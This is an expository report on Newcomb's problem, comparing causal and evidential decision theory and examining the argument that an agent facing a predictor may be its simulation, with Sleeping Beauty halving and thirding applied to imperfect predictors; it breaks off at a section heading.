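# Predictors modelled as simulations of the agent: when causal decision theory can use such models, and where they fail

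## Newcomb's problem, causal choice and beliefs about where you are

In decision theory, a predictor is a person or device that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. Theories of rational choice disagree about such problems because the agent's act is strong evidence of what the predictor has done, yet appears to come too late to influence it. One proposal treats the predictor as running a simulation of the agent, so that an agent facing the choice cannot be sure whether it is the original or the copy. The proposal draws on the theory of causal choice and the study of self-locating belief, which concerns what an agent should believe about its own place in the world.

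### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds a prize K of $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either a prize M of $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor forecast the choice earlier, and put M in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing but left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this.

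| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. Decision theorists call this dominance, but dominance arguments can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. Dominance is a good guide only when the columns do not depend on the row, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of dependence matters.

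Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest average payoff, weighted by probability. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the opaque box being full. The money is already there or not, so the agent's choice cannot change q. One-boxing is worth qM and two-boxing is worth qM + K. Two-boxing is worth K more whatever q is, so under CDT the agent should take both boxes.

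Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes the best outcomes most likely. The probability of a full box does depend on the act under this rule. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing is worth rM and two-boxing is worth (1 − r)M + K. At r = 0.99, these values are $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever r exceeds 1/2 + K/(2M), which is 50.05% with these prizes.

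Causal theorists justify setting such evidence aside by pointing to more ordinary cases with the same structure. Suppose a medical condition causes both a pleasant, harmless habit and a later illness. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. Or suppose two psychological twins in separate rooms play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If one twin cooperates, she has excellent evidence that the other does too, but she cannot cause the other to cooperate. Causal theorists hold that a good decision produces good outcomes and not merely signs of them, and they apply the same reasoning to the million.

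### Why two-boxers are not rich

The obvious objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) gives what has become the standard answer for two-boxers, which is that they never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, and the predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) reports a related point from James Joyce, another defender of CDT, that with the contents of the box held fixed, the causal reasoner makes the best of its situation and the evidential reasoner does not. In *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021), a two-boxer concludes that the mark of rational choice is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, rather than the wealth it ends up with.

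This is a respectable defence. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that the complaint has not settled the debate, and note that for any decision theory one can invent a problem that pays people for following a different one. They therefore look for a case in which a causal reasoner loses money it could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore holds $3 with probability 0.25, for an expected loss of $0.25. But at least one box certainly contains money, so the buyer must assign at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, and buying that one has a causal expected value of at least $0.50. A buyer who follows CDT will therefore buy a box, provided they have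 no coin or other random device that the seller cannot predict. Lewis's answer does not help here, because the buyer could have kept the dollar by taking neither box.

Evidential reasoners can also look foolish. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about two professors, one a causal reasoner and the other an evidential one. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger into special wall sockets and getting shocked. Each socket has already predicted whether he will touch it, and touching gives the better result whatever the prediction was. Professor Evidentia prepares to shock a visitor for the visitor's own good, because a device would have given the visitor twenty shocks the week before if it had predicted that Evidentia would hold back. The visitor offers to say whether that happened, but Evidentia covers her ears, since either answer would make the new shock pointless. Elga holds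 that the two situations are the same in all essentials, and suspects that inessential details mislead our intuitions in at least one of them. If so, our revulsion at either professor is weak evidence about who chose well.

### Policies, and the view from before the problem

The two camps largely agree that, before the predictor examines the agent, a causal reasoner would commit itself to one-boxing, and would pay for the means to do so, because the commitment can still affect what goes into the box. After the examination, a causal reasoner that has made no such commitment takes both boxes. Many causal theorists accept this and say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. It is therefore useful to compare the act a theory endorses at the moment of choice with the behaviour the agent would have wanted to settle on earlier.

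A policy makes that comparison exact. It consists of the probabilities with which the agent takes each available action. Always one-boxing is a policy, and so is rolling a die and one-boxing only on a six. In Newcomb's problem a single number p, the probability of one-boxing, describes the whole policy. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with that same probability p. The agent takes the opaque box in any case, which is worth pM on average, and takes the transparent box as well with probability 1 − p, which adds (1 − p)K. The expected payoff is

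pM + (1 − p)K = K + p(M − K).

The expected payoff rises steadily with the probability p of one-boxing, from $1,000 at p = 0, through $500,500 at p = 1/2, to $1,000,000 at p = 1. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff judged before the problem begins, counting everything that varies with the policy. Here, that policy is to one-box for certain.

On a causal reading, the best policy "before the problem begins" depends on how far in advance the agent chooses it and on how the predictor works. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the prediction rests on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner still wants to two-box at every later date. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an odder example, in which an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans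 its brain on Friday, and it faces the boxes on Saturday. From the standpoint of Thursday's decision, the best plan for Saturday is causally to one-box, because the scan is still to come. Without the peppermint, the agent's first decision comes after the scan, so the best plan is to take both boxes, though it is hard to believe that a peppermint should matter.

Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by reading "ex ante" evidentially, as this report does from here on. To evaluate a policy, one supposes that the agent has it, works out what the predictor and everything else would then probably have done, and averages the payoffs. When and how the prediction was made matter only through their effect on its accuracy.

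Evidential decision theory (EDT) does not always recommend the choice that is optimal ex ante. If both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent that has looked inside can learn nothing more about their contents from its own choice, so it takes both, even though it would have committed to one-boxing beforehand.

### Ratifiable policies

A causal reasoner evaluates one act at one decision point and holds everything else fixed, including its own behaviour at other times. It therefore needs some belief about its own policy before it can evaluate the act. Suppose experimenters wake an agent twice, and at the second waking it does not remember the first. Each time, it can pay $1 to press a button, and it wins $10 only if it presses both times. If it presses on the other occasion with probability p, pressing now has an expected value of 10p − 1 dollars, which is positive only if p is above 1/10.

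The same need arises when a predictor is involved, because the agent can infer what the predictor has probably done from what it expects itself to do. In Death in Damascus, a man in Damascus knows that Death will come for him at midnight in whichever city Death has predicted he will be in, Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city he expects to be in, he should choose the other, so he can't follow either plan without expecting the alternative to be better.

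Richard Jeffrey introduced the notion of ratifiability with such self-knowledge in mind, originally as an addition to evidential decision theory. In the causal version, a policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in deviating at one decision point. To check this, Cooper and colleagues assign each action a causal expected value in the following way:

- for each decision point at which the agent might be, work out the expected payoff of taking the action there while following the policy everywhere else;
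- multiply by the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that this is where it is;
- add up the results.

A policy is ratifiable when every action to which it gives positive probability has the highest value by this measure. Neither of the man's two plans is ratifiable. Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable if Death cannot foresee how it will land, because the two cities are then equally dangerous and the man gains nothing by overriding the coin. This is one reason to allow randomised policies. Even when they are allowed, a problem may have several ratifiable policies or none.

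In Newcomb's problem, if an agent is certain that it is standing in front of the boxes after the prediction, two-boxing is better by K whatever the agent expects itself to do, so p = 0 is the only ratifiable policy. That policy earns $1,000, while the ex ante optimal policy earns $1,000,000. The second step of the calculation doesn't change the result, because the agent assigns all its credence to a single decision point.

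### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem is the standard test case for credence about one's own location. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) brought it to wide attention. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. She knows the arrangements. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

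Halvers answer 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once. They argue that she learns nothing new about the coin when she wakes, so her credence should stay at 1/2.

Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads. Elga also gives an argument that doesn't rely on repetition. Beauty may be in any of three situations, which are heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. The two tails situations belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike, so she should give them equal credence. If she is told that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could wait to toss the fair coin until after Monday's waking. So before she learns the day, she should give heads and Monday the same credence as tails and Monday. All three situations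 therefore get equal credence, 1/3 each.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halving** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Thirding** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both answers face difficulties. Thirders must accept that Beauty's credence in heads drops between Sunday and Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and could foresee the drop on Sunday. Elga accepts this, arguing that her position in time has become relevant to the coin in a way that it was not before. Halvers face a problem when Beauty learns that it is Monday. If she updates in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. Lewisian halvers (after David Lewis) accept the 2/3, whereas "double halvers" deny that she should update in the ordinary way.

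*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) reports that most published positions are thirder, and adds a new argument for that side. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence about the coin and cannot tell which day it is, so she gives some credence to heads and Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that combination, because they don't wake her on Tuesday after heads, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she gave the four combinations of coin and day equal credence in the dream, it falls to 1/3. A halfer can object that Beauty does not dream in the original story, but Ackermans replies that nothing in the story forbids it. The argument applies mainly to Lewisian halfers, who could still retreat to double halving.

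Both answers extend to any problem in which an agent cannot tell which of several decision points it is at. Generalised thirding, also called the self-indication assumption, makes the credence in each decision point proportional to the expected number of times it occurs. Each of Beauty's three possible wakings occurs 1/2 times on average, so each gets credence 1/3. Halving keeps the prior odds between possible worlds and divides each world's probability equally among the copies of the agent, or the wakings, in it.

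Rules of this kind can change what a causal reasoner does, because the value it assigns to each act depends on its credence in being at each decision point. The causal argument for two-boxing assumed that the agent knows it is choosing after the predictor has finished. An agent that gave some credence to being at an earlier point, where its choice helps determine what goes into the box, would calculate different expected values. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner with suitable self-locating beliefs can reach the ex ante optimal policy.

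## The argument that you may be the predictor's simulation

Suppose a predictor makes its forecast by showing two boxes to a detailed simulation of the agent. To the simulation, this seems to be the real problem. If the agent is that simulation, it chooses before the predictor decides whether to fill the real box, and its choice causes the predictor to fill that box or leave it empty.

### Aaronson and Neal

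In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He then argues that a reliable predictor must contain such a thing, because people can let a choice depend on whatever they like. In his example, someone facing the boxes remembers a counsellor from summer camp, counts the letters in a few remembered phrases, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that foresees this choice must also foresee the memory and the counting. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you. He concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you cannot tell whether you are that copy. Pinching yourself does not help, since the copy does the same and draws the same conclusion. Aaronson recommends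 taking one box, and holds that this does not require the future to influence the past. He restated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where the person and the simulation are two entities, separated in space and time, that share interests.

The statistician Radford Neal reached the same idea independently in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He reports that *Mind* had rejected a paper he wrote on it twenty years earlier. The 2006 paper is mostly about self-locating belief, and it uses Newcomb's problem to warn that people often accept a fantastic assumption in a thought experiment, then reason from premises that hold only in the ordinary world. Neal says he would find the case for taking both boxes convincing if philosophers had not overlooked how the predictor could be so accurate. He argues that any part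 of a person's memory can affect a difficult choice, so the only plausible method is to measure the brain in detail and simulate it. This is far beyond present ability, and may be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. But anyone who assumes such a predictor must also accept that it runs the simulation. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation is a second conscious being, and the participant cannot know whether they are the original person or the simulation.

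### The premises and the arithmetic

The argument has five premises:

1. The predictor runs something that chooses as the agent does.
2. The agent cannot tell whether it is that thing or the real person.
3. The agent's credence in being the simulation is high enough.
4. Whichever of the two it is, the agent cares about what the real person receives.
5. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

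Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If it is the simulation, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in a box that the real person will take either way. If it is the real person, the contents are already fixed and one-boxing forgoes $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues give the same figure.

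A causal reasoner must also have a belief about what its counterpart does, meaning the real person if it is the simulation and the simulation if it is the real person. This belief changes the two expected values but not the gap between them:

| Expected choice of the counterpart | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $499,500 |
| Both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 | $499,500 |

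One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy. Without the doubt about who it is, the same agent had two-boxing as its only ratifiable policy.

If an agent has credence c that it is the simulation, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by cM − (1 − c)K. The agent is therefore indifferent when c equals K/(M + K), which is 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%, and prefers one-boxing when c is higher.

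The threshold is low because the large prize is so much bigger than the small one. If the large prize were $10,000 and the agent's credence in being the simulation were 5%, one-boxing would have an expected gain of $500 from the case where the agent is the simulation and an expected loss of $950 from the case where it is not, so a causal reasoner would take both boxes. The ex ante optimal policy would still be to take one box, for $10,000 instead of $1,000. With equal credences, the causal reasoner's choice cannot conflict with the optimal policy, because one-boxing's expected advantage is (M − K)/2, which is positive exactly when M is greater than K, and the ex ante payoff K + p(M − K) rises with p under the same condition. How an agent should divide its credence is harder to determine when the predictor sometimes errs.

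None of this involves backward causation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post whose author arrived at the argument independently of earlier versions, prompted a long exchange on this point, and its author replied by listing the events in order. The predictor scans the person and starts the simulation, the simulation chooses, the predictor settles the contents of the real box, and then the person chooses. Only the simulation's choice affects the box. One commenter added that being unsure of one's place in a causal chain is ordinary. Someone may know from family lore that they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild, and CDT can handle that uncertainty.

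A reader of Aaronson's blog proposed assuming that he was the simulation and taking one simulated box, so that his real self could take both real ones. This would pay $1,001,000, but nobody can carry it out, because the real person has the same evidence and reasons in the same way. He also assumes that he is the simulation and takes one box.

### Does accurate prediction take a simulation?

Other readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the agent could base its choice on any memory or feeling, so the predictor has to be ready for all of them. Another reader pointed out that people have limited powers of computation and cannot base a choice on just anything. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor must reproduce whatever the choice might be sensitive to, and so must create another instance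 of the agent at least for the moment of choosing. One reader's objection is harder to answer: if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. Many people have a settled view of Newcomb's problem, and a predictor can forecast their choices without simulating them.

Neal argued in 2006 that anyone who wants the problem taken seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how such accuracy could come about without simulation or backward causation. This demand seems fair for a predictor who is almost never wrong. But CDT and EDT disagree once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and ordinary statistical methods might achieve that.

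Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts this and distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the first, the predictor is of a kind that could exist today and exploits statistical patterns in participants and their histories. He argues that a participant who faces such a predictor should take both boxes. In his view, only nearly perfect prediction requires simulating a participant's thoughts, and then CDT recommends taking one box. He concludes that CDT gives the correct answer in every version. If he is right about how predictors work, the simulation argument supports one-boxing in only some of the cases where one-boxers recommend it. It gives no reason to take one box when the predictor is right 80% of the time and works from school grades and place of birth.

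Cooper and colleagues consider extending this argument to predictors that run no literal simulation. Perhaps the agent should still identify with the prediction and think that it might itself be an entity in the predictor's mind. One justification is that whether an agent identifies with something ought to depend only on that thing's behavioural or functional properties. If the agent believes that something will act exactly as the agent does, perhaps it should treat that thing as an exact copy of itself.

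This is much less convincing than the original argument as a claim about where the agent might be. The functionalism Neal relies on concerns the whole organisation of a mind. A single matching output is a far weaker resemblance, and it is hard to see how an agent now weighing reasons and recalling its childhood could be a table entry that reads "one box". Aaronson's definition counts anything that predicts your behaviour as you, but he conceded in the comments that this was his definition of an emulation, so it is not evidence that the prediction has a point of view.

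A loose standard also causes trouble in the medical case, where a condition causes both a harmless habit and a later illness. If everyone with the condition has the habit and nobody else does, the condition matches the agent's behaviour as well as any prediction could. An agent that identified with whatever matched its behaviour might identify with the condition and give up the habit to avoid the illness, which causal theorists regard as the evidential reasoner's mistake. They could reply that nothing in how a medical condition works resembles choosing, but the same is true of some ways of predicting, such as reading a gene.

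On a more modest reading, the agent's credence in being the prediction is a device that lets causal reasoning reach good policies, not an opinion about where the agent is. Cooper and colleagues lean somewhat towards this reading. They leave the mechanism of dependence open and describe the simulation interpretation as resting on "causalist, or perhaps pseudo-causalist, grounds". On this reading, it no longer matters whether a prediction could be conscious, but the argument loses its original appeal, which was that an agent in this position really would be uncertain who it was.

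### Has the argument changed the problem?

A two-boxer can object that the simulation does not belong in Newcomb's problem, because the agent in that problem knows that the prediction has already been made. One of the conditions Neal (2026) lists as uncontroversial is that participants, while deliberating, ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about the set-up. A simulated participant is mistaken about it, because the predictor has not yet filled any boxes. Neal grants that one might think simulation violates the conditions of the problem, and his argument for one-boxing assumes that the scenario is legitimate.

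Defenders of the argument reply that the predictor's accuracy depends on the simulation sharing the person's certainty that the boxes are already full or empty. If the simulated room had a sign reading "This is a simulation", the simulated agent could take one box while the real person took both, and the forecast would be wrong. So the simulation must have the same evidence as the person. The simulation is mistaken about the boxes, but neither agent can tell whether it is the simulation. If an author stipulates that the agent knows it is real, CDT recommends taking both boxes, but it is unclear how the agent could know this.

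Someone who rejects functionalism can answer that simulations have no experiences, so an agent that is having an experience can conclude that it is real. The simulation would produce the same words without experiencing anything and would take both boxes, so the real person would find the opaque box empty. That outcome does not refute the agent's reasoning, since two-boxers have always accepted that they will end up with $1,000. The simulation argument therefore gives people with this view of consciousness no reason to take only the opaque box.

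Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal (2006) argues that this loses its force once the agent understands its situation. He says the friend may not exist, because the predictor may be simulating only the agent, and that a friend who does exist and understands the situation will advise taking one box. This last claim seems right only if the friend also suspects that he is simulated. A friend who knew that he and the participant were both real would still advise taking both boxes.

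The 0.1% threshold is so low that doubts unrelated to simulation can also meet it. Another commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that a long run of correct predictions is better evidence that the predictor cheats, by changing the contents after each choice, than that it runs simulations. A causal reasoner who gave cheating even a 0.2% chance would take one box. Decision theorists stipulate that the predictor doesn't cheat, because otherwise the problem would not test anything, and a two-boxer may want to rule out simulation in the same way. An honest predictor is easy to imagine, so ruling out cheating leaves the problem intact, but if Aaronson and Neal are right about how prediction works, ruling out simulation might also rule out the nearly perfect predictor.

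### Whose money?

The premise that the simulation cares what the real agent earns is the easiest to overlook. Neal stated it openly in 2006, supposing that the simulated "you" has sympathy for the real one, or that "you" had meant to give the money to charity all along. Aaronson made it explicit only in a comment, where he said that by assumption the goal is to maximise the earnings of the "you" in the real world. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that its theory may fail here, but adds that anyone designing a utility-maximising agent would want to build this concern into it.

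If a simulation cares only about itself and the predictor will switch it off as soon as it has chosen, nothing it does can benefit it. A selfish agent that is unsure whether it is the simulation therefore gives no weight to the case in which it is. If it is real, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. At equal credences two-boxing leads by $500, and it stays ahead at any credence short of certainty that the agent is the simulation.

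The simulation needs very little concern for the real person, however. Suppose it values a dollar for the real person at w dollars of its own. If the agent thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, one-boxing has the higher expected value when wM exceeds K, that is, when w is above 0.001. Most people would probably care that much about someone who shares all their memories. The issue does not arise for an agent whose aims do not refer to itself, such as one that wants a charity to have the money.

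The premise still restricts what the agent may want, and decision theorists do not usually respond to a bad outcome by telling the agent to have different preferences. The restriction matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two exact copies of a deterministic program sit in separate rooms with identical inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Both must make the same choice, so they will get either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. It would be very odd to take the $1,000. Yet a causal reasoner takes it even if it is unsure which copy it is, because it does better by taking the $1,000 in either case.

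In Newcomb's problem only one person is paid, and both that person and the simulation can want whoever is paid to be rich. In the twin case both copies receive money, so being unsure which one you are does not give you a reason to care about the other. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by attaching a single utility function to the final outcome, which stays the same at every decision point where the agent might be. An agent that might be its twin therefore still values the original agent's payoff, so the setup assumes the premise about caring. The twin case is a good reason to deny that uncertainty about who you are can rescue CDT in general, and the reason is stronger when the twins can be told apart. It is not an objection to the narrower claim that an agent with the right concerns, facing a predictor that really simulates it, has a causal reason to take one box.

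Another objection is that the argument has little to do with why one-boxing seems right. Suppose you can practise with play money as often as you like. The opaque box is full whenever you take it alone and empty whenever you take both, however elaborately you try to outwit the predictor. By the time real money appears, most people would expect $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from two, without having thought about simulations. This is a fair point about psychology, but a causal theorist who accepts the argument's premises does not need them to explain anyone's intuitions. Practice runs in which every trick fails are also evidence that the predictor is tracking the agent's thoughts closely.

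### A box you can see into

The advice that follows from the argument is most surprising when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. To make this prediction, it shows a simulated agent a full box. An agent who now sees a full box seems to know everything relevant, and can take the extra $1,000 as well.

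What the agent sees is not conclusive, though, because the simulation sees the same thing. A policy now has two parts, one for seeing a full box and one for seeing an empty box. When a problem has several possible observations, Cooper and colleagues fix the policy for all but one and examine the choice at the remaining one. Suppose the policy is to take one box after seeing it full and both boxes after seeing it empty.

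- If the agent is the simulation and takes one box, the predictor fills the real box, and the real person sees it full, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000. If the simulation takes both, the real person sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. One-boxing is better by $999,000.
- If the agent is the real person, the money is there and one-boxing is worse by $1,000.

At equal credences, one-boxing leads by 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000. The lead is $500 smaller than with an opaque box because a person who finds the box empty still collects the $1,000. The lowest credence in being the simulation that suffices for one-boxing is K/M, which is exactly 0.1%. An agent who sees an empty box takes both, because only the real person can see one and the agent therefore knows it is real.

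An agent that sees a full box may expect to take both boxes. If that is its policy, the predictor leaves the real box empty, so only the simulation ever sees a full box. The agent should then be certain that it is the simulation, which makes one-boxing better by the whole $1,000,000. Taking both boxes after seeing a full one is therefore not ratifiable.

Under EDT, an agent that sees that the box is full should take both boxes, if it assumes that it is looking at the real box. An evidential reasoner that thinks it may be the simulation cannot assume this. If it takes both boxes after seeing a full one, that is evidence that it is the simulation and that the real box will be empty.

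*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. An agent who hears that the coin landed tails seems to have nothing to gain by paying. But suppose the predictor makes its forecast only on heads, by telling a simulated agent that the coin landed tails. The agent who hears "tails" may then be that simulation. If the agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, the expected value of paying exceeds that of refusing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950.

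### One choice that settles both

Another broadly causal argument for one-boxing is that the agent's choice influences both the act and the prediction. As Neal describes the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's position, the agent in effect decided before the prediction was made, even if it had never considered the question, because deliberation merely reveals a view it already held. Neal objects that this contradicts common sense, since people do reconsider and reach quite different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, which is a view of the same kind. In Cooper and colleagues' rough picture of such views, the agent chooses an abstract fact about what an agent like it decides in a situation like this, and both the act and the prediction follow from that fact.

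In the simulation argument, by contrast, the agent influences either the prediction or the physical act, and does not know which. If one choice settles both and the predictor is perfect, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. The lead of $999,000 is exactly twice the lead in the simulation argument at equal credences. The view that one choice settles both requires no minimum credence and no sympathy for anyone else, since the chooser is the person who gets paid. It also implies that the selfish twins should cooperate. But while the simulation argument uses only ordinary causes, a causal theorist who adopts this view must accept either that an abstract fact can influence a box in roughly the way a cause does, or that people settle decisions before they think about them.

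The two approaches also behave differently when an agent chooses more than once. Suppose a button costs $1 a press and pays $10 only if the agent presses it at both wakings. If one choice settled both occasions, pressing would earn $8 and not pressing would earn nothing. But a causal reasoner who expects not to press at the other waking expects pressing now to lose $1. Simulations do not remove this difficulty, because an agent who may be one of several copies still evaluates one copy's choice while holding the others fixed. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) states that, in a class of problems that includes many familiar ones, the best overall policy is always consistent with causal reasoning that uses thirder credences, but a policy can be consistent with such reasoning without being the best.

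## Imperfect predictors and how to divide credence among copies

A predictor that always simulates the agent faithfully never makes a mistake. To apply the simulation argument to a less reliable predictor, an agent needs a model of how the errors arise. Cooper and colleagues propose one for a predictor that is right 75% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box with probability 1/2 without examining the agent. The box is then full with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 if the agent one-boxes and 1/4 if the agent two-boxes. With the usual prizes, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

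The coin need not be fair. Let m be the probability that the predictor simulates the agent rather than guessing, and let a be its accuracy. The forecast is always right when the predictor simulates and right half the time when it guesses, so a = m + (1 − m)/2, which gives m = 2a − 1. A predictor with 99% accuracy simulates with probability 0.98, and one with 50% accuracy never simulates. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability mp + (1 − m)/2, and the ex ante payoff is

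[mp + (1 − m)/2]M + (1 − p)K.

This is linear in p with slope mM − K, so one-boxing is the ex ante optimal policy exactly when mM exceeds K. Equivalently, the accuracy a must exceed 1/2 + K/(2M), which is also the threshold for an evidential reasoner in the original problem.

### How likely is it that you are the simulation?

When the predictor simulates, two agents face the choice, and when it guesses, only one does. This is the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with the simulation and the real person in place of the two wakings after tails. Halvers and thirders therefore disagree here for the same reasons as before. For the 75% predictor, their credences are:

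| | Simulation | Real, predictor simulated | Real, predictor guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halving** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Thirding** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In general, halving gives credence m/2 to being the simulation. Thirding gives m/(1 + m), because the real choice occurs once and the simulated one occurs m times on average.

A causal reasoner can now compare the two acts. If it is the simulation, one-boxing gains M. If it is real, one-boxing loses K. Under thirding, the expected lead of one-boxing is

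[m/(1 + m)]M − [1/(1 + m)]K = (mM − K)/(1 + m),

which is positive exactly when mM exceeds K. This is the ex ante condition. Under halving, the lead is

(m/2)M − (1 − m/2)K = [mM − (2 − m)K]/2,

so the agent one-boxes only when mM exceeds (2 − m)K. Since 2 − m is greater than 1 for any predictor that sometimes guesses, a causal reasoner who uses halving takes both boxes too often.

With the usual prizes, the way credence is divided hardly matters, because one-boxing becomes better at an accuracy of 50.05% for a thirder and 50.10% for a halver. But suppose M is $2,500, K is $1,000 and the predictor is right 75% of the time. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so one-boxing is better by $250. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is better by about $167 and takes one box. A halver calculates the advantage of one-boxing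 as 0.25 × $2,500 − 0.75 × $1,000 = −$125 and takes both. At this accuracy and with K at $1,000, the two disagree whenever M is between $2,000 and $3,000.

The halver's answer also depends on how the errors arise. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent, but a quarter of the time it does the opposite of what the simulation's choice calls for. It is still right 75% of the time, and every policy has the same ex ante payoff as before. There are always two copies, so both rules give credence 1/2 to being the simulation. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $1,250, so the expected lead of one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,250 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $125. A halver who took both boxes under the coin model takes one here. The thirder takes one box under both models, which is an advantage of the thirder's rule because an agent may know a predictor's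 track record without knowing what causes its mistakes.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result for additive games, in which the total payoff is the sum of the amounts earned at separate decision points. In these games, a causal reasoner who uses thirding always maximises the ex ante payoff, while one who uses halving sometimes does not. The coin model is additive because the simulation's choice contributes M or nothing and the real person's choice contributes K or nothing.

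*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a bet that shows the halver's mistake more starkly. In Beauty's terms, at every waking she may accept a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A causal halver values the bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 and always accepts. She then wins $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, when she wakes twice, for an average loss of $0.45. A thirder declines. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends halvers by arguing that being exploitable in this way does not make Beauty irrational. Even if that is right, halving is a poor guide for a causal reasoner seeking the ex ante optimal policy.

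### Why thirding works for exact copies

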